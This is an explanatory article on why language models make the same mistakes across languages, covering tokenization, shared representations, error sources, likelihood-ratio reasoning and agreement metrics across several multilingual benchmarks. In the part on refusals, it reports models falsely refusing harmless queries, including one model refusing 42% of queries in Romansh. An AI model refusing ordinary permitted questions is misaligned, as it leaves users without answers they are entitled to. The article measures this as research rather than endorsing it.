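# What Failures That Are the Same in Every Language Reveal About Where Language Models Go Wrong

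## What does it mean for a model to fail the same way in every language?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Most widely used models work in many languages, so a user can ask one model the same question in English, Hindi and Swahili and compare the replies. Researchers do this systematically because the pattern of mistakes across languages is a clue to their causes. A mistake that appears in every language probably has a different cause from one that appears only in Swahili. How far that reasoning can go depends on how a model learns its languages.

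### One model, many languages

Developers train a single model on a very large body of text in which some languages are much better represented than others. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages. English takes up so much of that archive that the organisation began a project in December 2024 to counter the imbalance. Languages with a lot of available text are called high-resource and those with little are called low-resource, though studies draw the line in different places.

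Developers can sample smaller languages more heavily than their share of the available text, but this only partly corrects the imbalance. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), a paper on a compact model for classifying and searching text, describes a mix in which each non-English language's share is proportional to the square root of its available text. A language with a hundred times more text than another therefore gets only ten times the share. English still makes up 47.5% of the first training stage, while Russian, the largest of the others, makes up 4.7% and Yiddish 0.05%. One of the more multilingual models is the open Swiss model that Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Apertus*. Its training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the data is in languages other than English.

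Before text reaches the model, a program cuts it into tokens, which are common words, parts of words or single characters. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) explains that the usual method builds its list of tokens by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text. English dominates the sample, so common English words end up as one token each, while a Hindi or Bangla word is often split into several. With the token list of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a Hindi sentence needs 4.8 times as many tokens as its English counterpart. GPT-4o's larger list cuts that to 1.6, though a sentence in Shan, a language of Myanmar, still needs about eight times as many as in English. The tokens don't show that the Hindi and English words for "bridge" have the same meaning, so the model has to learn that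 from its training text.

Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. The larger version of Apertus has 80 layers, and its list is 8,192 numbers long. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this list the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token it could produce next. The same layers handle every language, so a Hindi and an English question about a bridge may set off the same internal activity where their content is the same. This is called a shared representation. Each language may instead have its own representation, and experiments are needed to measure how much the languages share.

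Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across the whole collection of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal settings to improve the predictions. Most of what a model can state about the world comes from this stage. In the second stage, developers train the model on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies, so that it follows instructions and turns down harmful requests. The part of this stage that concerns acceptable behaviour is called alignment training. The second stage can cover far fewer languages than pretraining. For Apertus, it used 149 languages, compared with 1,811 in pretraining. A model may therefore be trained on plenty of text in a language but on no examples of refusals in it.

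### Wrong everywhere, and wrong in the same way

A model that gets a question wrong in every language may give the same wrong answer in all of them or several different ones. Suppose a fictional bridge, the Lindholm Bridge, opened in 1931, and someone asks a model for the year in four languages. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Invented outcome | English | German | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
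| Same wrong answer | 1913 | 1913 | 1913 | 1913 |
| Different wrong answers | 1928 | 1935 | 1913 | 1940 |
| One language wrong | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 | 1940 |

A model that answers 1913 in all four languages has a language-invariant failure, meaning that it gives the same wrong answer when the request is in a different language. The term also covers behaviour, such as refusing a harmless question in all four languages. If only the Swahili answer is wrong, the failure is language-dependent, because it appears in some languages but not in others for the same request.

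If the model gives a different wrong year in each of the four languages, neither term applies, because it is wrong in every language but no single failure recurs. Its accuracy is zero out of four, the same as if it had answered 1913 every time, so the two cases can only be told apart by looking at the wrong answers.

Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages, whether right or wrong. It varies widely between models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Excluding refusals, GPT-5.4's answers agreed across all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, compared with 50.0% for a Mistral model.

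High consistency across languages can merely reflect accuracy. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model that is always right is always consistent, and therefore treats pairs of answers separately according to whether both, one or neither is correct. However, in *MultiLoKo*, a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) note that a model may carry knowledge between languages very well and be "simply consistently wrong".

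Years are easy to compare across languages because 1913 is the same answer in any language. With names and phrases, someone has to judge whether two answers in different scripts are equivalent. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that impractical for their data, so their consistency measure counts only agreement on correct answers and can't detect language-invariant failures.

### Where an error can arise

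Something can go wrong at six points between the question and the score: reading the prompt, finding the stored content, the stored content itself, deciding whether to answer, wording the answer, and scoring it. The order is for convenience, since some of these steps overlap in a real model.

A model can fail because it misreads the question. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows Qwen3-4B, a small open model, getting a Swahili word problem wrong because it ignores the condition that one orange is bad. Models misread more often in languages they handle poorly, especially low-resource ones, so these failures mostly depend on the language. For Latvian, *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) classed about 34% of errors as failures of comprehension. If a model misreads the same question in several languages,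 its answers will usually differ, since there's little reason for a Latvian misreading to match a Swahili one. An ambiguous question is an exception, because it can cause the same misreading in every language.

A model must also find the content it has stored, and it can fail to produce a fact it has. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave each model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to a fact and counted the fact as stored if the model could then supply it. They then asked four ordinary questions about the same fact without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed at least one of the four questions for roughly a quarter to a third of them. They failed most often on facts from little-visited pages and on questions that reversed the order in which the source text named things.

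Calderon and colleagues did not compare languages, but a Swahili question about something the model met only in English also departs from the training text, probably more drastically. Retrieval failures should therefore tend to depend on the language, with the best results in the language of the source. For an obscure fact, retrieval may fail in every language, and the output is then a guess.

The stored content may be wrong. If most of the text about the Lindholm Bridge wrongly gives 1913, and the model stores the fact once for all languages, it will answer 1913 in all four. This is the classic source of a language-invariant failure. If the model stores the fact separately for each language, a mistake in the Swahili text will affect only its Swahili answers. If it has stored nothing, it guesses. These guesses often differ between languages, but they can also agree. A model with no information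 about a country's capital might name the country's largest city in every language, and its answers would look the same as if it had stored a false fact once for all languages.

A model may refuse to answer even when the right content is available. The Mistral model in the Swiss study refused 42% of the queries in Romansh, a language with very few speakers. Hupkes and Bogoychev also found false refusals, and cite them as one reason chat models generally did worse on their test than base models, which have only been pretrained. A mistaken refusal will recur in every language if alignment training has produced a tendency to refuse that doesn't depend on language, but will vary between languages if that tendency depends on the wording of the training examples.

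A model can also find the right answer internally but fail to express it in the language of the question. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) read the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B, a small and by now old model, as if they were the last layer, to see which words they would predict (a method called the logit lens). In about a fifth of the failures, the correct answer appeared in these layers in English, but the model then gave a wrong answer in the language of the question. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) uses a word-translation task in 108 language pairs to argue that a model may solve a task internally but fail to put the solution into the target language. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a milder version, in which the model answers correctly but in English when the question was in another language.

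Wording errors depend on the language almost by definition and mostly don't occur in English, but they aren't always the main problem. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested models on questions that required combining two documents, sometimes in different languages. Models answered Arabic, Chinese and Russian questions in the wrong language more often when the documents were in other languages, but factual errors and imprecise answers still made up most of the errors.

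Last, the fault may lie in the test rather than the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions in MultiLoKo because the scoring program couldn't parse its replies, so it appeared to fail in English alone. When Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced human translations of their questions with machine translations, every model's average score fell, by between 2% and 34% of its former level, and they suspect that some of the translated questions had become unanswerable. A faulty answer key, by contrast, can create an apparent language-invariant failure. If the key gives 1913 as the year the Lindholm Bridge opened, a model that correctly answers 1931 in four languages will be marked wrong in all four.

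### From the pattern to a cause

When a model makes the same error across languages, the most likely causes are things the languages share, such as a single stored copy of a fact or a single answer key. If a failure appears in only one language, the cause is probably specific to that language, such as its training text, the model's command of it, or the translation of the test. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a version of this reasoning in *MUBENCH*, a collection of tests with the same questions in 61 languages. They interpret similar answers across languages, even wrong ones, as a sign of shared representations, and low consistency as a sign of fragmented ones.

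Failing the same way in every language narrows the possible causes but leaves more than one. The model could have answered 1913 in all four languages because it stores a single shared record with the wrong year. It could also have a separate record for each language, all with the same wrong year because German, Hindi and Swahili web pages copied the date from the same English page.

The obvious way to decide would be to look at the training text, but outsiders mostly can't. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases of open models and found only two that adequately reported which languages the data contained. Hupkes and Bogoychev had the same problem. Most of the models they tested answered local questions better in the local language than in English, which suggests poor transfer between languages. But they could not rank the models on transfer,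 because one model's English data may have contained more of the local facts than another's.

It works better to change one step and measure the effect. On a set of school-level mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B got 96.5% right in English and 29.3% in Swahili, a gap that misreading, weak reasoning or bad wording could each explain. When Kang and colleagues placed a correct English translation of the problem at the start of the model's reasoning, accuracy on the Swahili problems rose to 88.0%. They also took the answer from the reasoning instead of the final reply, to recover any answer the model had reached but worded badly, and accuracy rose only to 31.7%. Most of the gap on these problems therefore came from reading. The same experiment could well give a different result for questions that depend on stored facts, such as the year a bridge opened, because word problems need hardly any.

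## Why is a shared wrong answer stronger evidence than a shared right one?

Suppose someone asks a model in English and then in German when the Lindholm Bridge opened, and it correctly answers 1931 both times. It may have stored the date once and used it for both languages, or it may have learned the date separately from English and German pages and stored it twice. Texts in different languages tend to agree on true facts because the facts are true, so two matching right answers reveal little about how the model stores the fact.

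Now suppose the model gives the same wrong year, 1913, in both languages. There is only one right year but many wrong ones, so two separate mistakes would rarely match. The match makes it more likely that both answers have a common source, such as a single stored record. How much more likely depends on how easily the model could make the same mistake twice independently.

### The argument from identical mistakes

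Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) made this argument in *Separating form and meaning*, a study of GPT-3.5, the model behind the early versions of ChatGPT. They tested it on two tasks in English, German and Chinese. In PAWS-X, the model judges whether two sentences made of nearly the same words have the same meaning. In XNLI, it judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The model translated the questions itself, so a change of answer between languages couldn't come from an outside translator who had understood the question differently.

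The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed the same after translation, split by whether the model had answered correctly in the original language.

| Comparison | PAWS-X, right | PAWS-X, wrong | XNLI, right | XNLI, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same English question asked twice | 99 | 98 | 99 | 96 |
| English to German | 89 | 67 | 77 | 66 |
| English to Chinese | 78 | 71 | 71 | 57 |
| German to English | 92 | 72 | 83 | 45 |
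| Chinese to English | 82 | 52 | 80 | 50 |

When given the same English question twice, the model nearly always repeated its mistake, so its errors were not random. When the question was translated, it repeated wrong answers less often than right ones. Ohmer and colleagues concluded that the model had worked out at least some of the right answers separately in each language.

A year later, in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, the same researchers (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) widened the range of questions to include simple facts, such as writers' birth years and the cities where companies have their headquarters, and compared English with German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. They explained that a shared error is better evidence because a model could learn it separately in two languages only if the training text in both contained the same error. The model they tested, GPT-3.5, was again more consistent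 when it was right. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the reasoning.

The gap in consistency between right and wrong answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it is arithmetic. GPT-3.5 got 77 of every 100 PAWS-X questions right in English. When the questions were translated into German, about eight of its right answers became wrong and about eight of its wrong answers became right. That is roughly a tenth of the 77 right answers but a third of the 23 wrong ones, so the wrong answers look much less stable even though the same number changed in each direction. On any yes/no task where a model is equally accurate in two languages, and right more than half the time, its wrong answers will look less consistent unless none of its answers change.

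Comparing the figures with chance is more useful. The model got 24% of the questions wrong in its German translation. If its errors in the two languages were unrelated, about 24% of its English mistakes would have recurred in German, but 67% did. Some of that overlap arises because a hard question is hard in any language. Still, the result is compatible with a good deal of sharing between languages, a rather different conclusion from the one Ohmer and colleagues emphasised.

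### How much one match is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is.

When a model gets a four-option question wrong in two languages, it has chosen one of three wrong options each time. If the two errors are independent and each wrong option is equally likely, they match one time in three. If the errors have a common source, we might assume they match 90% of the time, which allows for an occasional slip. A match is then 2.7 times as likely with a common source as with independent errors (0.90 versus 0.33). Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now put the probability of a common source at 73%.

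Two right answers to the same question always match, whether or not they have a common source, so the match itself has a likelihood ratio of 1. The fact that both are right is weak evidence of a common source. If a model that is right in English would also be right in German 90% of the time with a shared record and 80% of the time with separate ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1.

Some wrong options are usually more attractive than others, because exam writers include plausible ones on purpose. The reasoning so far has assumed that they are equally attractive. If about 83% of the wrong answers in each language go to one tempting option, independent errors will coincide about 70% of the time, and a match will favour a common source by only about 1.3 to 1.

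| Question that the model gets wrong in both languages | Independent errors match | A match favours a common source by |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| Four options, wrong ones equally attractive | 33% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Four options, one of them tempting | 70% | 1.3 to 1 |
| Open question, 20 equally plausible wrong answers | 5% | 18 to 1 |

Real tests often include tempting wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions with four options. When both models were wrong, they picked the same option substantially more often than the one third expected from random errors, and accurate models agreed more than weak ones. Two closely related Llama models agreed 97%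 of the time when both were wrong.

These studies compared different models rather than different languages, so they provide a baseline. Unless one model derives from the other, two models have no stored record in common, so when they make the same mistake, the cause must be the question or something similar in their training. If errors match 87% of the time for such reasons alone, a match between a model's English and Hindi answers is almost no evidence that they share a stored record (0.90 to 0.87). The evidence is stronger if a model agrees with itself across languages more than it agrees with other models in one language. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern for several small open models.

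If the questions are independent, the evidence from each one multiplies. Ten matches at 2.7 to 1 give about 20,000 to 1, while ten at 1.3 to 1 give only about 12 to 1. If a common source produces a mismatch 10% of the time and independent errors produce one 67% of the time, each mismatch favours independence by 6.7 to 1, which cancels nearly two matches at 2.7 to 1. A few striking matches can therefore mislead anyone who doesn't also count the wrong answers that differed.

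### Why open questions reveal more

Without a list of options, a model can be wrong in many more ways. If it doesn't know when the bridge opened and guesses evenly among 20 plausible wrong years, two independent guesses match 5% of the time. The 18 to 1 in the table comes from this figure. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability of a chance match between open-ended wrong answers as close to zero.

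That is too generous when there is an obvious guess. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* describes a question in Italian about where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. When the model had to work through the question in English, it named the University of Buenos Aires, which is the obvious guess for an Argentine lawyer in any language. When it could choose the language, it chose Spanish and correctly named the National University of La Plata.

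The set of plausible wrong answers can also be small. When GPT-3.5 gave different answers to two wordings of the same question about an Olympic downhill medallist, it usually named someone who had won another medal in that race or who had won a different competition. Each race has only two other medallists, so it isn't that surprising if two wrong answers match by chance. Even 1913 is a plausible wrong answer, since it is 1931 with two digits swapped, and a typist in any language could make that slip. A shared answer of 1907 would be harder to explain as a coincidence, because no such simple slip produces it.

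### Measuring agreement over many questions

The simplest way to compare two whole sets of answers is raw overlap, the share of questions on which the model's top answer is the same in both languages. Han and colleagues use it in MUBENCH. Raw overlap rises with accuracy, because a model that is 95% right in each of two languages must give the same answer in both on at least 90% of the questions.

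Agreement between languages can also be high for a model that has learned nothing about the task. On MultiNLI, which has the same three options as XNLI, Han and colleagues found that a small version of Google's Gemma 3 was right 32.7% of the time on average, no better than guessing. Yet its answers matched on 86.2% of questions across pairs of languages. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, but its answers matched on only 74.6% of questions. Most likely the small model picks the same option nearly every time, regardless of the question or the language.

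Another measure, RankC, ranks all the candidate answers in each language by the probability the model assigns them. It then compares the top answer, the top two, the top three and so on across languages, with most weight on the top. Han and colleagues object that only the first choice matters for a question such as the capital of China, so differences lower in the ranking can distort the result. Mishra and colleagues object that RankC doesn't take accuracy into account.

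Goel and colleagues devised a score that does allow for it, chance-adjusted agreement. They built it to compare two models, and Mishra and colleagues applied it to one model in two languages. In its simplest form the score is

score = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

where observed is the raw overlap, and expected is the overlap that two independent sets of answers would have if they were equally accurate:

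expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (C − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies in the two languages and C is the number of options. The first term is the probability that both answers are right. In the second, (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) is the probability that both are wrong, and dividing by the number of wrong options gives the probability that both are the same wrong answer. A score of 0 means the answers agree as often as independent ones would, a negative score means they agree less often, and 1 means they always agree. An older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement, so a model that was always wrong in two languages would get a perfect score even if its wrong answers never matched.

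Suppose a model answers the same 100 four-option questions in two languages, getting 80 right in one and 60 right in the other. It gets 58 right in both and 18 wrong in both, and on 12 of those 18 it picks the same wrong option.

| | Observed | Expected by chance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 58 | 48.0 | 10.0 |
| Same wrong option in both | 12 | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| Total agreement | 70 | 50.7 | 19.3 |

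The score is (0.70 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or about 0.39. It couldn't have reached 1 because, as Ohmer and colleagues pointed out in 2024, a gap in accuracy limits agreement. A right answer in one language can't match a wrong answer in the other. With accuracies of 80% and 60%, agreement can be at most 80%, so the highest possible score is 0.59.

About half of the excess comes from shared right answers, which makes the score a flawed measure of shared errors. The formula treats every question as equally difficult, but a model tends to get the easy ones right in both languages, and this alone pushes the score above zero. In a six-question example from Mishra and colleagues, two sets of answers are both right on five questions and pick different wrong answers on the sixth. The score is about 0.45, although the two sets have no wrong answer in common.

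The formula also doesn't account for fixed habits, because it assumes that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the wrong options. Applied to the small Gemma model's average figures on MultiNLI, it gives about 0.79, which would normally indicate very similar errors. Cohen's kappa, an older statistic from studies of human raters, would reveal the habit because it estimates chance agreement from how often each option is picked. Goel and colleagues reject kappa for ordinary multiple-choice tests because the order of the options is arbitrary, so "option A" means something different in each question. They also note that kappa doesn't correct for accuracy.

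The full score uses the probability that the model gives each option, not just its top choice. This picks up differences that the top answer doesn't show, but makes the result harder to interpret. In another example from Mishra and colleagues, the model gives the same top answer in both languages to all three questions, each time with a probability of 50%, but the runner-up, which gets 45%, differs between the languages. Raw overlap is 100%, RankC is 0.88 and the full score is −0.13. Even if the probabilities had been identical in both languages, the full score would have been only +0.13, because it treats the two answers as if they were drawn at random from the model's probabilities. A low score can therefore reflect uncertainty rather than inconsistency between languages.

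It is better to examine shared errors directly. In the 100-question example, 12 of the 18 double errors match, or 67%. Independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options would produce about 6 matches, and a common source that works 90% of the time would produce about 16. When mismatches are counted as well as matches, the result favours the common source over evenly spread errors by less than 2 to 1. Independent errors with a tempting option, which match 70% of the time, explain the result far better than either, and so does a mixture in which roughly six in ten of the errors have a common source and the rest are random. The count alone can't decide between those two.

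Published studies often don't report how often a model's wrong answers match across languages. *SWORD* (2026), which tests whether models reject distorted facts, compares languages by the overlap between the statements models get right in each, so it doesn't measure shared mistakes. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* comes closer, because it sorts pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right. Agreement rose from 49.8% to 74.1% when the model worked through each question in several languages, while the improvement in accuracy alone would have raised it only to 68.1%. The remaining six points are a real gain in consistency, but the published figure combines all three groups, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from matching errors.

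### Other ways to get the same mistake

Even many identical errors don't show that their common source is inside the model. The training text in two languages can contain the same error, though Ohmer and colleagues considered this unlikely. People translate encyclopedia articles and news reports, and much of the web is machine-translated. A model with separate records for each language can then repeat one mistake in all of them, as with the copied date of the Lindholm Bridge. Some falsehoods also spread without anyone copying a page. The belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon is common in many languages, and a model could learn it separately in each.

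A single record and separate records learned from copied pages both make a match likely, so more matches don't help tell them apart. If the probability of a match is 90% in both cases, the likelihood ratio between them is still 1 after a hundred matches.

Translated text may also lead a model to form shared records, so the two explanations are harder to separate. Han and colleagues trained six small models from scratch on English and Chinese, and in four of them replaced 2% or 8% of the text with English passages and their Chinese translations. Those four models gave more consistent answers and improved mostly in Chinese. Han and colleagues interpret this as abilities transferring from English. But for factual questions, agreement would also rise if the model read the same statement in both languages and stored it twice.

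It is easier to rule out that the model chose a wrong answer because the option was tempting. Researchers can ask the question without options and see whether the model still gives the same wrong answer. They can also ask unrelated models in a single language. If all of them choose the same wrong answer, the cause is probably the question or a widespread belief, rather than how one model stores its languages. Shuffling the options shows whether a model always picks the same letter. If unrelated models agree on an answer that the test marks wrong, the answer key is also worth checking.

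Copied falsehoods are harder to rule out, but the two explanations predict different answers when the texts disagree. Suppose the English pages give 1913 and the Hindi pages correctly give 1931. A model with separate records should get the date right in Hindi. If it answers 1913 in Hindi, copying from the Hindi pages can't be the reason, and a shared record dominated by the English text becomes much more likely. To run this test, researchers need to know what date the model's Hindi training text gave for the bridge.

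## Which mistakes recur across languages, and how often?

One of the few direct counts of mistakes that stay the same across languages uses Poland's licensing exams for doctors and dentists. The national examination centre publishes many of these exams in both Polish and English, with translations by its own experts. In *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer*, Grzybowski, Pokrywka and colleagues (2024) gave both versions to a range of models. For four of the models, they recorded whether the wrong answers in Polish and English matched. Each question has five options, four of them wrong, so two wrong answers chosen at random would match 25% of the time.

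In the table, "same" and "different" are percentages of all questions, and "match" is the share of double errors in which the model picked the same wrong option.

| Model | Medical: same | Different | Match | Dental: same | Different | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.3 | 0.9 | 87% | 15.3 | 4.4 | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1 | 2.8 | 76% | 20.1 | 7.9 | 72% |
| Meditron3-70B (a medical model) | 18.8 | 4.0 | 83% | 37.0 | 8.1 | 82% |
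| Bielik 11B (a Polish model) | 21.5 | 8.3 | 72% | 32.5 | 14.6 | 69% |

For GPT-4o, language-invariant failures were about as common as failures in only one language, which made up 6.9% of the medical questions and 14.3% of the dental ones. Grzybowski and colleagues call the matches strong evidence that knowledge passes between languages. That claim seems too strong, because different models answering questions on Colombian law in a single language also matched 87% of the time. Medical exams presumably contain tempting wrong options too, which could lead a model to the same mistake in every language.

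Grzybowski and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's answers in two languages to find uncertain answers. This would help only a little. In Polish, GPT-4o got about 10% of the medical questions and 26% of the dental questions wrong. If a user kept only the Polish answers that matched its English ones, 7% of the medical answers and 19% of the dental answers would still be wrong.

In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on three sets of reasoning questions. Among 11,401 cases in which a model's English answer agreed with its Chinese or Spanish one, both answers were wrong in 225, or 2%. The tests differ too much to tell how much of the improvement over GPT-4o is real, and one of the three sets consists of yes/no questions, where any two wrong answers match.

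Shared failure is much more common on local knowledge. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams, each paired with an English translation. On questions about a particular region, GPT-5.5 was wrong 23.2% of the time in the original language. The published averages imply that it was wrong in both languages 18.8% of the time, so about 81% of its original-language errors were also errors in English. For the four strongest commercial models, this share ranges from 75% to 82%. Random guessing in English would miss 75% of the same questions. So when one of these models answers a regional question wrong in the original language, asking it in English helps no more than guessing would.

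When a model answers a question correctly in only one language, that language is usually the original for commercial models and English for open ones. The original language accounted for 61% to 73% of these questions for commercial models, compared with 36% to 61% for open models. Romanou and colleagues also tested each model in each language separately and found 210 statistically significant differences for the commercial models, 208 of which favoured the original language. Some of this advantage may come from the English translations, which GPT-5.5 produced and people did not fully check. A local term that loses its meaning in English would make the question harder in English only.

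### A model compared with itself and with other models

Researchers can't tell from any of these counts whether a mistake is particular to one model or one that any model would make on the same question. To find out, they need to compare models as well as languages.

Mishra and colleagues did this with eight small open models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. Each model answered the same 13,844 exam-style questions in 20 languages, from English to Amharic. The questions came from GlobalMMLU, a translated version of a widely used English test. For every pair of languages, the researchers calculated chance-adjusted agreement, which accounts for the model's accuracy in each language.

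Average agreement rose with the model's size and accuracy (a correlation of 0.79 with each). Eight models are a small sample, and the score also rises with confidence, so a larger model could score higher just by giving the same answers more confidently. As on MultiNLI, greater accuracy doesn't guarantee more agreement. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Han and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much more accurate than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but its answers agreed across pairs of languages on only 47% of questions, compared with 74% for Gemma. The two models answered in different formats, which may explain part of the gap.

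Agreement was higher in science and mathematics than in the humanities and social sciences. Mishra and colleagues had expected this because cultural norms influence answers about ethics or sociology. Translation could also contribute to the difference, since equations change less in translation than moral philosophy does.

The comparison between models is more useful for finding the cause of an error, because it gives the baseline that matches between languages have to exceed. That baseline is high, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows with data from two public leaderboards. On one, which covers 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On the other, which covers 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the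 same company or with the same basic design matched more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

If two languages match 60% of the time without a common source inside the model and 90% of the time with one, a match favours a common source by only 1.5 to 1.

Mishra and colleagues found that each of the eight models agreed with itself across languages more than it agreed with other models in the same language. The table shows how large the difference was, calculated from their published test statistics. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen pair of languages within one model scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison with another model. If there were no difference, the probability would be 50%.

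| Model | Chance-adjusted agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 99.7% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 78% |
| Gemma 7B | 91% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 86% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 69% | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3 14B | 72% | 72% |

The smallest Gemma has the largest difference, perhaps because it consistently prefers one option, as a version of this model seemed to do on MultiNLI. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found this kind of preference by rotating the order of the options. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern in the errors, apart from overall skill, depended on the option's letter rather than the question. It came mainly from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

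Cohen's kappa corrects for habits of this kind but not for accuracy, so neither column is fully reliable. By kappa, the smallest Qwen no longer agrees with itself significantly more than with other models. The largest model in each family agrees with itself more than with other models on both measures, so these models probably make some mistakes of their own in multiple languages.

Average agreement between different models also rose with the number of Wikipedia articles in the language (a correlation of 0.92). Perhaps developers all draw on the same text in well-documented languages, while in Amharic the models are closer to guessing. Whatever the reason, a baseline for agreement measured in English may be too high for Amharic.

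A mistake that only one model makes points to that model's training or habits, while one that many unrelated models share may come from the question itself. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) used this idea to find faulty translations in a set of school mathematics problems by checking any question that most strong models failed. The method doesn't find every fault. For example, one translator had written "Thursday" for "Tuesday", but most models worked out the intended meaning and answered correctly.

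### Absent knowledge, false knowledge and faulty procedure

Suppose the Lindholm Bridge opened in 1931, and a model gives the same wrong answer in every language when asked how old the bridge was in 2000. The model may have no record of the opening date and guess. It may have stored the wrong date, such as 1913. Or it may have stored the correct date but subtracted wrongly. Scoring answers only as right or wrong doesn't distinguish these errors.

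Wrong answers with different causes respond differently to changes in the question. If the model has no record of the fact, its guesses will often change when someone rewords the question or shuffles the options, unless there is an obvious guess. If it has stored a false fact, it should give the same wrong answer after either change. If it gets a bridge's age wrong because it subtracts wrongly, it should also get other bridges' ages wrong, even when the question supplies the opening dates.

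Romanou and colleagues tested for missing knowledge on a large scale. Their questions covered fixed regional facts, both well-documented ones, such as major historical events, and ones that appear mainly in local sources, such as folk customs. They left out questions whose answer depends on the country, such as the voting age, because a model might have learned the right rule but apply another country's. They called a question "knowledge-dark" if a group of 23 models did no better than chance on it, whether it was asked in English or in the original language. They found that 13.6% of the questions were knowledge-dark. Among well-sampled countries, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest rates.

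| Country | Questions | Knowledge-dark | At chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 5,708 | 34.2% | 17.6% | 16.6% |
| Nigeria | 8,406 | 30.0% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Ethiopia | 2,013 | 25.3% | 9.2% | 16.1% |
| Paraguay | 2,897 | 17.4% | 11.0% | 6.4% |
| Iran | 7,175 | 16.8% | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Kenya | 2,189 | 15.2% | 6.5% | 8.7% |

Qatar, Israel and Hungary also exceed 30%, but each has fewer than 260 questions. The exams vary in difficulty by country, so small differences in the table mean little.

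Romanou and colleagues interpret these questions as testing knowledge that the models most plausibly lack. That fits the questions answered at chance level, where about six of 23 models would be right if they all guessed among four options. It fits the questions answered significantly below chance less well, because the models must be favouring a wrong option. They may have learned a falsehood, the wrong option may be tempting, or the answer key may be wrong. These below-chance questions make up about half of the knowledge-dark total in Ghana and nearly two-thirds in Ethiopia.

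A question can count as "dark" even if the best models answer it correctly. If all four commercial models were right and the other 19 chose a tempting wrong option, only 17% of the group would be right and the question would still be dark. The definition also doesn't depend on which wrong option each model chose, so a dark question isn't necessarily a language-invariant failure for any one model.

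TruthfulQA, a widely used test, has 817 questions, most of them about common misconceptions. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tested 12 models on the English questions and on professional translations into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. The models were less truthful in some languages than in others, but the gap was smaller than the researchers had expected. The models may store each misconception once and use it in every language, or they may have learned it separately in each language from web pages that repeat the same myths. The second explanation is likely enough, since four of the five languages are languages of Spain. Also, a model can give false answers at the same rate in two languages while failing different questions in each.

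Some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are also wrong or out of date, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on testing models for invented content.

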